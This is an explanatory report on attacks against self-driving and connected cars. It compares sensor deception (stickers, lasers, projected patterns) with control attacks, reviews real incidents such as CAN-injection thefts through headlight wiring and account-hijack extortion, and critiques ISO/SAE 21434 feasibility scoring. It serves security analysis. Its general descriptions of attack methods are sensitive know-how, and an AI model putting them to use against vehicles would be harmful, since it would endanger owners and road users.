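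*K* also varies greatly between networks. When Zhang, Keung and colleagues applied their method to three driving models on recorded video, the average steering error was 29.2° for one, 25.6° for another and 3.54° for the third. These errors are not values of *K*, but they suggest the bound could be much more useful for some designs than for others. Xiong and Chang do not measure *K* for the policies they attack.

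The calculation is also harder for a policy with memory, because a false observation can stay in memory and affect the policy's commands after the attack has stopped. *K* would then have to cover the effect of the whole history of false inputs. The simple version of the argument does not cover the policies with memory that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found more robust.

Training can make a policy less sensitive to changes in its input. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) limits how far a driving policy's acceleration may differ between a clean observation and an altered one. The effect is similar to reducing *K* around the training observations, but this does not guarantee a small *K* everywhere. *K* should also not be too small, because a policy that hardly responds to small changes in its input may brake too late for a distant pedestrian who appears as only a few dark pixels.

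## Which attacks have happened outside research, and is that changing?

Outside research, people who attack cars electronically mostly want to steal them or extort money from their owners, and neither requires controlling a moving car. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately crashing a car by deceiving its sensors or by sending false commands to its steering or brakes.

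The best-known suspected attack is the 2013 crash that killed the American journalist Michael Hastings, whose car hit a tree in Los Angeles. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, said the crash was consistent with a cyberattack on the car. But many ordinary high-speed crashes would also be consistent with one, and the coroner ruled the death an accident.

### Thefts through a headlight

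In 2022, thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 from outside the home of Ian Tabor, a car-security researcher near London. The Drive's *Shadetree Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight Wiring* describes the technique. Thieves connect a ready-made device to the wiring behind a headlight. The device sends CAN messages that imitate the owner's key, which lets the thieves unlock the car, start it and drive away.

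This is the closest that ordinary criminals are known to have come to the control attacks in the research. The thieves exploit the same weakness in CAN, but their job is much easier than steering a moving car, because the car is parked, they can touch it, and they want it to do something it does every day.

The thieves also don't need to understand CAN. According to SlashGear's *This Headlight Hack Makes Toyotas Easy Pickings For Thieves*, anyone can buy one of the devices. The designers have already done the difficult work, so buyers can carry out the attack with little skill. A control attack can therefore become easy if enough people will pay for it.

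It is unclear how many thefts happen this way. *Car Thefts Keep Falling* (Walford, 2026) reports that US police recorded 268,415 stolen vehicles in the first half of 2026, 21% fewer than a year earlier. That figure covers all thefts, including those with a stolen key or a tow truck.

### Hijacked accounts and disabled cars

Other criminals attack the online services that connect owners to their cars. In *Hackers lock out and extort Li Auto smart car owners in Russia*, Cimpanu (2026) describes how hackers took over owners' accounts, locked them out of their cars and demanded $500 to $600 to restore access. At least 20 members of an owners' club confirmed that they had been attacked, and the true number of victims is probably higher because many owners are not members. In an earlier wave in July 2025, the hackers demanded more than $3,000.

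According to *Li Auto owners in Russia lose cars to account hijacks* (2026), the hijackings disabled the app and also made screens go dark, stopped climate control and kept some engines from starting. Li Auto's official distributor in Russia confirmed the account thefts. One owner was still able to drive away using the physical key.

In January 2026, hackers attacked the systems of Delta, a Russian car-alarm company. Some customers said they could not use Delta's app to unlock or start their cars, as McManus (2026) reports in the BBC article *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*

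Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* argues that disabling many vehicles at once is a more realistic danger than driving one remotely. It cites a Norwegian investigation that found manufacturers had kept remote access to some systems on Chinese-built electric buses. The authorities worried that someone could shut the buses down rather than drive them. An attacker who wants to cause disruption or demand a ransom gains little from controlling the steering.

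### Satellite interference meant for someone else

Interference with satellite positioning is common, but it rarely targets self-driving cars. Some drivers use jammers to hide from an employer or a toll system, and thieves use them to stop a stolen car from reporting its position. In 2013, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a fine of almost $32,000 for a driver whose jammer, meant to hide the position of a company truck, had disrupted a landing-guidance system at Newark airport.

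Governments also broadcast false navigation signals, usually to confuse drones or missiles, and these affect any receiver within range. In 2016, people driving near the Kremlin found that their navigation apps placed them at an airport on the outskirts of Moscow. A human driver can ignore such an error, but a driverless car has to detect it. There seems to be no confirmed case of interference sending a driverless car off the road, but few driverless cars have operated where strong interference is common.

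### Stopping a robotaxi with a cone

In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis run by Cruise and Waymo without using any electronics. They put traffic cones on the bonnets, and the taxis stayed where they were until someone removed the cones.

Police in Denver believe that one man has thrown eggs at Waymo taxis about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the man blocked the taxis with his own car and traffic cones. Waymo says it has had to take the taxis out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. A spokesperson for the district attorney said the office did not believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage. Officials are still investigating.

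Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that the man's car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival rideshare firm. He may therefore have a grievance against Waymo as a competitor, but nobody has established his motive.

Blocking a taxi with cones or a car is not a sensor-level attack, because the sensors correctly detect real objects and the taxi should stop. Egg on a camera or lidar could blind it, but Stumpf does not report that any sensor failed. These incidents help explain why nobody seems to use a laser to create ghost vehicles on city streets, since a cone is enough to stop a driverless taxi.

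A stopped taxi can also put its passenger in danger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes how vandals in San Francisco attacked a Waymo with a passenger inside, who could do little about it. Studies that count only collisions would miss this kind of harm.

### What 413 software flaws do and don't measure

Statistics on software flaws are more systematic than news reports, but they count flaws rather than attacks. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes a study by Basu and colleagues (2026) of 413 automotive software flaws reported between January 2022 and September 2024. External applications, such as phone apps and web services, accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, chip systems and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics, which transmits data about the car, for 14.8%.

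The share of flaws in external applications had grown since 2010–2019. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* reports an even larger share outside the car, with 321 flaws, or 49.5% of its total, including 245 in cloud platforms. The two studies sort flaws differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But both fit the recent crimes, in which hackers attacked accounts and servers instead of breaking into the car itself.

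Basu warns that a reported flaw may not be remotely exploitable and may not give access to driving controls. Whether an attacker can get from an entertainment system to the brakes depends on how well the manufacturer has separated them. The study also can't establish what share of cars hackers could attack.

The US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited lists only 17 automotive-relevant flaws from the study period, or about 4% if all 17 were among the 413. Cars share chips and software libraries with phones and servers, so attackers may have exploited even these 17 flaws there rather than in cars.

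The totals also depend heavily on what counts as automotive. The 413 flaws amount to about 150 a year, but Basu's earlier *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) found 1,663 over seven years, or nearly 240 a year. Public databases also miss some flaws. VicOne's *At a Crossroads* (2026) counts 174 previously unknown flaws that researchers have demonstrated since 2024 at Pwn2Own Automotive, a hacking competition. VicOne sells automotive security products, so it has an interest in emphasising hidden risks, but the competition results are good evidence that the databases are incomplete.

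### Why the absence of malicious crashes proves little

Tamás Pentz, head of intelligence at the Hungarian company PCA Cyber Security, told McManus that most car flaws appear only in research. Pentz said there was no record of criminals carrying out such attacks, either because they lacked the technology or because the return was low.

If criminals lack the technology, attacks could increase as soon as someone sells it, as happened with the headlight device. If the attacks make too little money, better tools may change little, because a thief who crashes a car has nothing to sell. People who want to kill a particular person or frighten the public don't need to make money, but they have simpler methods.

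Pentz considers spying the most frightening use of a hacked car, since a car can reveal where its owner goes and who is in it. A spy would want the car to keep driving normally, so successful attacks of this kind may never be recorded.

Attacks on sensors are particularly hard to notice afterwards. A laser or projector leaves no mark on the car. The car's log might show a sudden obstacle followed by hard braking. This looks much like an ordinary false detection, so an investigator would have little reason to suspect an attack.

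The public databases of software flaws also have no equivalent for sensors. They list weaknesses in particular products, so a sticker on a stop sign would not normally get an entry. The records contain more control attacks than sensor attacks, but we can't conclude from this that control attacks are more common.

Driverless cars have also driven relatively few miles. Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars have covered more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so at that rate Waymo accounts for about one mile in 15,000.

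If malicious crashes happen at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is *e^(−rn)*, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Even if Waymo could recognise every such crash and had never had one, 270 million miles would rule out only rates above one per 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. That is close to the rate at which people die on American roads from all causes, so a clean record over this distance is compatible with a serious problem. Attackers may also become more interested as driverless cars become more common.

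### One junction or a whole fleet

A deceptive sign's design can spread online, but someone still has to put up every copy. A software flaw can exist in far more cars than a sign can affect. *Experts warn 2.2 million cars could be at risk of hijacking* (Cawley, 2026) reports a warning about a flaw that attackers could exploit over Bluetooth, though they would have to be near each car. To reach a whole fleet at once, attackers need a flaw they can exploit over the internet or through a company's servers.

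Driverless taxis are unusually uniform, which matters for both sensor attacks and control attacks. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 taxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). If the taxis all make the same mistake about construction sites, they may also all be vulnerable to the same pattern or laser signal. An attacker who found a deception that worked on one taxi could then expect it to work on many others.

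| Weakness | What one attack can reach | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network that a sticker fools | Cars that pass the sticker | Retrain the network and send out an update |
| A lidar with predictable pulses | Usually one car at a time | Detect the attack in software, or fit a better lidar |
| Exposed CAN wiring | One parked car | Update the ECUs if they can check messages; otherwise replace parts |
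| A flaw in an infotainment unit | One car at a time or a whole model, depending on the connection | Update it remotely if the car allows this |
| A flaw in the maker's account system | Potentially every connected car | Fix the company's servers |

Manufacturers can repair software faster than hardware, at least in principle. According to Carscoops, remote updates can deliver fixes to millions of cars overnight. Fixing some sensor weaknesses requires new parts, such as shielding against radio interference or an infrared filter for a camera. But a software update cannot fully protect many ECUs on older cars, because they have too little computing power to authenticate messages.

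A repair also has to be installed in each car. After thieves discovered that many Hyundai and Kia models in the United States lacked an electronic immobiliser, the companies began offering a free software update in 2023, but dealers had to install it. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) describes a forecast that thefts of the most vulnerable models in Los Angeles will remain above normal until at least 2042.

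Equipment from other companies is also a problem. *Aftermarket Anti-Theft Device Owners Don't Know How Vulnerable They Are To Hacking* (Hughes, 2026) describes a security system that used-car dealers often install. The system can stay dormant in a car if the owner does not use it, and hackers can activate it. The car maker's updates may not cover such devices.

A robotaxi company can replace sensors much more easily than a maker of private cars can. It knows where its vehicles are, and replacing a sensor on 4,000 taxis is expensive but manageable. The carmaker would have to persuade a million private owners to visit a dealer.

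### Is AI making control attacks cheaper?

Finding a way into a car is one of the hardest parts of a control attack, so AI that finds software flaws could make these attacks easier. AI tools already find flaws in general-purpose software, but that is only indirect evidence that they could do the same for cars.

PCA Cyber Security identified 265 new automotive flaws in the first quarter of 2026, 28% more than in the previous quarter and 105% more than a year earlier, according to *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities surge 105%, PCA says* (Lagonsin, 2026).

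The rise is weak evidence that AI is responsible, since cars also contain more connected software every year and more researchers are testing them. Lagonsin does not attribute the rise to AI.

PCA judged that attackers could exploit 88% of these flaws without specialised tools or extensive preparation. But a flaw can be easy to exploit without giving access to the steering. One in a phone app, for example, might reveal only a car's location. PCA sells security testing, so it benefits from concern about these numbers.

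AI probably helps most with the early steps of a control attack. Infotainment units run much of the same software as phones and servers, so tools that find flaws in phones and servers should also work on cars. Basu and colleagues scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and identified 827 vulnerable libraries. When someone publishes a flaw in a widely used library, a website's operator can install the fix within days, but a car maker may have to wait for a supplier, test the new version and update every affected model. Attackers can exploit the flaw during that delay, and AI gives them more flaws to choose from.

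The later steps depend more on the particular car. The team that steered the Nissan Leaf, for example, needed a test bench made of real parts. AI can speed up the analysis of software and recorded CAN traffic, but someone still has to obtain the hardware and test the attack on it. AI therefore helps attackers less against cars than against websites, although it could still save a skilled team months of work.

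Defenders have the same AI tools. Mike Hawes, chief executive of the British motor industry's trade association, told McManus that manufacturers use them to identify vulnerabilities and respond faster. But finding a flaw doesn't protect a car until the fix is installed, and SecurityBrief UK reports that PCA advises companies to verify that patches are present.

In a 2026 survey that McManus cites, 83% of automotive software developers thought cars were likely to become significant targets for hackers within three years. Developers know their products well, but this is a forecast, and they could have meant either more account hijackings or attacks on steering. An AI-assisted team could provide better evidence by repeating something like the Leaf attack on a newer car and publishing the time and cost.

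## How do automotive security standards score the two?

Car makers have to decide which attacks to defend against, usually before anyone has tried those attacks on the cars. The main standard for this is ISO/SAE 21434, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE published in 2021. It gives analysts a procedure for scoring any attack, but it does not rank sensor attacks against control attacks. The same attack can score as very easy or very hard, depending on the scoring method and on whether the attacker is inventing the attack or copying it.

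### From an asset to a risk value

The procedure, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), starts with an asset, which is anything that needs protection, such as a car's steering commands. A damage scenario describes the harm that could result if the asset is compromised, such as the car swerving into oncoming traffic. A threat scenario describes how an attacker could cause that harm, in this case by forging steering commands. An attack path lists the steps, such as taking over the infotainment unit, getting past the gateway and sending the forged messages.

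Analysts rate the impact of the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, money, the car's operation and privacy. They rate the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest one. Analysts then combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

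### Three ways to rate feasibility

The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, give the values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
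| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A lower total means an easier attack. Feasibility is high for totals up to 13, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low from 25 up. Other publications give slightly different points. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), which describes the older standard behind this method, gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months, which is enough to change an attack's rating.

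The second method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws. It multiplies four numbers:

*E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U*.

*V* depends on how the attacker reaches the target, *C* on the attack's complexity, *P* on the access rights it requires, and *U* on whether a user has to help. A higher *E* means an easier attack.

The attack-vector method rates an attack only by how the attacker reaches the target. An attack over the internet gets a high rating, one from an adjacent network such as Bluetooth gets medium, one that needs local access gets low, and one that needs physical access gets very low.

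### Three attacks, invented and copied

The table scores three attacks using the attack-potential method, with points listed in the order of the five factors above. The scores are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Attack | Attacker | Points | Total and rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed object deceives a camera | Inventor | 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 24, low | An expert needs months to find a pattern that works on a real car |
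| | Copier | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 1, high | Anyone can print a published pattern and put it beside a road |
| Remote takeover of the steering | Inventor | 19 + 8 + 0 + 1 + 4 | 32, very low | Several specialists have to get past a series of barriers |
| | Copier | 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 | 9, high | A proficient attacker follows known steps against an unpatched car |
| Tap on wiring behind a headlight, to steal the car | Inventor | 17 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 | 31, very low | An expert has to decode the messages and build a device |
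| | Copier | 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 4 | 8, high | A thief buys the device and needs a few minutes beside a parked car |

Every attack scores 0 for knowledge because attackers can learn what they need from published software, spare parts or a car they own. Breier and Hou also recommend scoring knowledge this way.

The printed object is the easiest of the three attacks to invent, but all three are rated highly feasible to copy, because scores of 1 and 9 points receive the same rating.

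Small changes in the assumptions can alter these results. If the inventor finds a working pattern in three weeks instead of two months, the time score falls from 17 to 4 and the total from 24 to 11, which moves the rating from low to high. If the pattern works only when the attacker has the car's own neural network, which the manufacturer keeps strictly confidential, the total rises from 24 to 35.

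Giving the copier a single point also assumes that the pattern works on the passing car. When researchers tried published sticker attacks on four commercial cars, only 2 of 30 combinations worked. None of the five factors directly measures how often an attack succeeds, so a low-effort attack that usually fails can get the same score as one that usually works.

Breier and Hou found an even wider spread for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check. The first attacker scores 27 points, which is very low feasibility. Someone repeating the attack scores 11 on their own car or a spare part, 15 in a workshop, and 21 on a stranger's car. The same attack on the same chip therefore gets all four feasibility ratings, and its risk value for damage with a major impact ranges from 1 to 4.

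Smart card certification avoids part of this problem by scoring how hard an attack is to invent separately from how hard it is to repeat. ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate the two. Breier and Hou therefore recommend rating hardware attacks by how hard they are to repeat, because a car can stay in use for well over a decade and attack methods spread in that time. This makes sense for exposed wiring, which is hard to fix in cars already on the road. It is less clear for a remote flaw that the manufacturer can patch within days of learning about it, because the attack may no longer work by the time someone tries to repeat it.

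### Why the attack-vector method favours remote attacks

The attack-vector method rates taking over a car's steering through the internet as highly feasible, whether it takes an afternoon or two years of work by specialists. It gives tapping the wire behind a headlight a very low feasibility rating because the attacker has to touch the car. Yet thieves with no understanding of CAN have stolen cars this way, while only researchers are known to have taken over steering remotely.

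The CVSS-based method has a similar bias. Breier and Hou calculate that an attack with physical access can never score above 0.91, so it always counts as very low, the rating for scores up to 1.05. A complex attack over the internet that needs no access rights and no help from a user scores about 2.2, more than twice as high as the easiest possible physical attack.

A feasibility rating is supposed to measure how easy an attack is to carry out. Remote attacks deserve special attention because they can reach many cars, but their reach doesn't make them easier.

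The same bias can affect how thoroughly a company tests its defences. In the standard's example, the level of security work, from 1 to 4, depends only on the impact and the attack vector. Physical attacks get level 1 if the impact is moderate or major and level 2 if it is severe.

An attack that uses a printed object, such as a poster beside the road, fits these categories poorly. The "physical" category suits attackers who touch the car's electronics, which this attack doesn't require. An analyst who counts the attack as physical has to rate its feasibility very low, while one who treats the camera's view as a kind of adjacent connection would rate it medium.

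Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, judged feasibility without using a point system. They gave a medium feasibility rating to a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They rated its risk as high because it could cause a crash.

### The riskier attack can be the harder one

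The standard's example risk matrix combines impact with feasibility. For a severe impact, the risk value rises from 2 at very low feasibility to 5 at high feasibility. For a major impact, it rises from 1 to 4. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists three combinations with a risk value of 3: moderate impact with high feasibility, major with medium, and severe with low.

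Suppose a copied sign makes a driverless taxi stop gently and block a lane for a few minutes. The attack is highly feasible but its impact is at most moderate, so its risk is at most 3. Suppose instead that malware makes the taxi swerve into traffic. If this control attack has medium feasibility, its severe impact gives it a risk of 4, so it is riskier than the sign attack even though it is harder.

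A different printed object could reverse this ranking. If it hides a stationary lorry from the taxi and causes a crash, the impact is severe and the risk is 5. The headlight theft has a risk of 4 because its financial impact is major, even though it may not injure anyone.

To set these values, an analyst has to know what the car will do. That is usually clear for a steering command that the car accepts, but sensor fusion, tracking or a map may correct a false detection before it affects the driving. Analysts will overrate many camera attacks if they assume that every missed lorry causes a crash, and underrate them if they assume that the other sensors will always catch the error.

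The feasibility points also don't count how many cars an attacker can reach. Breier and Hou add a separate measure, called leverage, for hardware attacks. Leverage is higher if breaking into one unit gives the attacker something that works on others, such as a secret key shared by every car of a model. When leverage is higher, their method requires stronger evidence that the hardware can resist the attack. A similar measure would help distinguish a deceptive sign at one junction from a flaw in a whole fleet.

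### Ghosh's comparison with STPA-Sec

Ghosh (2024), in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, applied ISO/SAE 21434 to software that classifies objects in a car's camera images. A sticker on the camera lens scored 4 points (high feasibility), malware that altered the classification software scored 18 (medium), and physical access to the car's internal network or an ECU scored 27 (very low). These scores support the view that deceiving a camera is easier than breaking into a car, but all three attacks targeted the camera system, so the scores cannot be used to compare a false image with a false steering command.

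Ghosh also mislabelled the feasibility of at least two attacks. A remote attack that creates lens flare scored 34 points, which is very low feasibility under the dissertation's thresholds, but Ghosh labelled it medium. Correcting the label would reduce the attack's safety risk from 4 to 1 under the dissertation's formula, or to 2 under the standard's example matrix. Ghosh labelled another remote attack high, although its score of 15 made it medium. Ghosh describes the values as examples, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of how feasible each attack is.

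Ghosh then analysed the same software with STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security). In this method, the analyst first defines what the system is supposed to do and which losses its designers cannot accept, such as a death. The analyst next identifies hazards that could lead to those losses, such as a car not stopping for an object in its path, and then examines how the system's parts interact with one another and with their surroundings, and what could make each interaction unsafe.

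This difference affects how each analysis treats a doctored stop sign. The assets in the ISO/SAE 21434 analysis were the camera, its images, the software, the computer and the connections between them, so the sign was not an asset. The STPA-Sec analysis covered the system's interactions with objects on the road, so the possible causes of a hazard included tape, paint and projected light on those objects.

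Ghosh concludes that ISO/SAE 21434 suits electronic components better than objects in a car's surroundings. STPA-Sec can identify the doctored sign but has no built-in way to rate feasibility or risk. Ghosh therefore proposes combining the two methods and adding a factor for how well the neural network withstands unusual or deceptive images. Ghosh also proposes dividing the risk by *1 + M*, where *M* is larger for attacks that the car can detect and control. For example, if *M* is 1, a risk of 5 becomes 2.5.

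This is one analyst's comparison on one piece of software, so it is weak evidence that STPA-Sec finds more attacks in practice. A careful analyst can also include a doctored sign in an ISO/SAE 21434 analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues did something similar by treating the integrity of the sensor data as an asset and a crafted object in the scene as a threat to it. The standard permits this, but its scoring method gives little help with the questions that follow, such as whether a pattern works from several angles.

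### Other criticisms of the scores

In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) developed a scoring system specifically for physical attacks on perception. They reviewed 56 papers and ranked eight kinds of attack by how likely someone is to use them in daily life. Printed images, patches and camouflage that covers a whole object ranked highest. They considered laser attacks less likely because the equipment is expensive (about $10,000), awkward to transport and easy for passers-by to notice.

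Portability and stealth help a real attacker, but ISO/SAE 21434 treats neither as a separate factor. Chakraborty and Chen define risk as the likelihood that someone will use an attack, regardless of how severe the result would be. Their ranking also leaves out attacks on the car's internal network, so it cannot show whether sensors are easier to attack than steering.

The choice of which attacks to include can determine which kind is rated easier, even before any scoring begins. Hoque and Hasan's *Autonomous Driving Security* lists sensors and road signs among the attacker's main ways in, but deliberately leaves out the security of CAN. Its list is useful for finding sensor attacks, but doesn't show whether they are easier than control attacks.

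Some criticism of the attack-potential method applies to every kind of attack. Breier and Hou cite work by Greiner and colleagues, who found that the method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts understand "window of opportunity" very differently. For example, in the headlight tap, an analyst who rates a few minutes beside a parked car as a difficult window rather than a moderate one adds 6 points, which changes the copier's rating from high to medium.

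### Misperception without an attacker

A car can misread its surroundings even when nobody is trying to deceive it. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety, covers electronics that malfunction. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers failures that occur without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog.

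*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 covers incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A limitation becomes dangerous only in certain circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) lists bad weather and an object's unusual appearance as possible triggers for a missed detection.

The standards overlap in the case of the stereo cameras that misjudge the distance of repeating patterns. The error falls under ISO 21448 if an ordinary fence causes it, but it is a security threat if an attacker causes it by projecting stripes onto a car. Engineers have to fix the same weakness in both cases, so Pavlitska and colleagues propose a joint safety and security analysis.

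The probabilities differ, though. A manufacturer might accept an error that requires a rare combination of pattern, angle and distance, because cars will seldom encounter it by chance, but an attacker can create that combination on purpose. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) partly avoids this problem by using the ISO 21448 process to examine what happens to the car once a sensor is compromised, however unlikely that is.

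### What UN Regulation 155 requires

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is binding in the countries that apply it, and manufacturers there must meet its security requirements to get a new type of vehicle approved. The regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and the authorities must refuse approval if a manufacturer leaves any out.

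| Threat on the list | Required or suggested response |
|---|---|
| Malicious internal messages, such as CAN messages | Consider measures to detect them |
| Flooding a CAN network to block genuine messages | Detect the attack and recover from it |
| Getting around a gateway to send CAN messages | Follow good practice in development and system design |
| Fake satellite-positioning messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
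| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Apply security controls to systems with remote access |
| Manipulating what a sensor measures, for example with a magnet | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

The list is more specific about attacks on internal messages than about attacks that fool cameras. It does not mention altered road signs, printed patches or lasers aimed at a lidar. Its responses to sensor attacks also fit those cases badly, since controlling remote access does not prevent someone from putting a sticker on a stop sign. Authentication can help a car reject a fake satellite message but not an altered road sign, because signs have no cryptographic signature.

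Manufacturers still can't simply ignore deceptive signs, because the regulation also requires them to consider "any other relevant risk". But it defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer could argue that a painted sign is not a cyber threat, so much depends on the approval authority. For other falsified driving data, the regulation suggests comparing several sources of information, which would be more useful than access control when a camera is deceived.

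### Revisions under way

A new edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is unlikely before 2029. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The working group plans to add guidance on threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), including at least two worked examples, but not to change the standard's scope or structure. So a worked example of an attack on a camera's input would probably be easier to add than a new method for perception attacks.

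A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is closer to completion. It develops the levels of security work and introduces "targeted attack feasibility", a target for how hard an attack should be after the manufacturer has added its defences. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (2025) expected the document to be published in early 2026, but Breier and Hou still described it as under publication in October. A manufacturer could use such a target to require that a known attack remain hard to copy, but it would still need a reliable way to measure how feasible it is to deceive a camera.

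## Which attackers should researchers study?

A car maker has to defend against every plausible attacker, but a research group has time to study only a few. Most groups that work on self-driving cars choose attackers who deceive the sensors, and there are good arguments for and against that choice.

### Should sensor attacks come first?

The main argument for studying sensor attacks first is that the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Far more people could put up a sticker than could get past an infotainment unit and a gateway. In their survey, Xu, Han and colleagues also describe stickers as "passive", meaning that the attacker can leave before the car arrives. A manufacturer can patch a software flaw, but it can't keep attackers from putting things in a camera's view, because the camera has to film the road.

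The main argument against studying sensor attacks is that many of them fool a detector without changing how the car drives. Researchers have tested few of them against sensor fusion. Sensor attacks also usually reach far fewer cars than a software flaw can.

An example with invented numbers shows why reach matters. Suppose people try to deceive driverless taxis with printed signs 1,000 times a year, and one attempt in 1,000 causes a crash. That averages one crash a year. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone takes over a fleet of 4,000 taxis and crashes a quarter of them. That also averages one crash a year, but all 1,000 crashes would happen at once, after years without a takeover. A taxi company can learn from the sign attacks as they happen, but it may get no chance to learn from a takeover.

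Supporters of sensor research can reply that the weak results come partly from studying weak attackers. Shen and colleagues got past sensor fusion by waiting for the right moment, and the moving-screen attack diverted simulated cars by adjusting when it failed. Supporters can also argue for a division of labour, since car makers already use signatures and gateways against intruders and hire specialists to test these defences, but few people outside machine learning know how a driving network will respond to a strange pattern.

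Under that division, though, a security specialist may stop after proving that an intruder can send CAN messages, while a machine-learning researcher may assume that no intruder can. Nobody then studies what the driving system should do when its commands are false. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* fills part of this gap by assuming that the break-in has already happened. Its attacker knows everything about the perception network and can intercept, change and insert traffic between the car's components. The tests used research platforms without commercial-grade security, so they are evidence of what an intruder could do after a break-in, but not of how likely a break-in is.

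Researchers have good reason to spend more time on sensor attacks because sensors are easy to access, but they should still study control attacks.

### A bag over the stop sign

Machine-learning researchers have had a similar argument about image classifiers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined work on defending classifiers against small changes to their inputs. More than fifty papers assumed roughly the same attacker, who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Many of them cited security as the reason, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible.

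Their best-known example is the stop sign. Someone who wants to cause crashes at a junction could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

This is a strong objection to studying invisible changes to signs. However, people notice a bag over a sign and will probably report it, while a pattern that affects only automated cars might stay up for weeks. The objection is weaker for other sensor attacks, because there is no equally simple way to hide a pedestrian from a lidar.

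Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker could change nothing and wait for the classifier to make an ordinary mistake, which they called the test set attack. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they make the classifier less accurate on normal images. Defences can also protect against only a very narrow range of changes. The best one then available for handwritten digits failed every time the researchers altered only the background and left the digit perfectly readable.

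Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared by many networks. Designers should also consider how often attackers will be present. In one of the paper's examples, a robust network was better than an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

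Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Let *A* be the ordinary network's accuracy and *p* the fraction of predictions that are under attack. If every attack fools the ordinary network, the robust network is as accurate under attack as it is normally, and all errors are equally harmful, then the robust network is worthwhile only if it gives up less than *pA* in accuracy. For example, if the ordinary network is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are under attack, the robust network must be more than 94.05% accurate.

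On the road, *p* is probably tiny. If one prediction in a million is under attack, the robust network is worth using only if it makes no more than about one extra error per million predictions. But an attacker can choose a place where a mistake is dangerous. If an error caused by an attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit rises to about one extra error per thousand predictions. The case for robust driving networks therefore depends heavily on *p* and on how much more harm an attacker's errors do, and nobody has measured either.

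### What real attackers do

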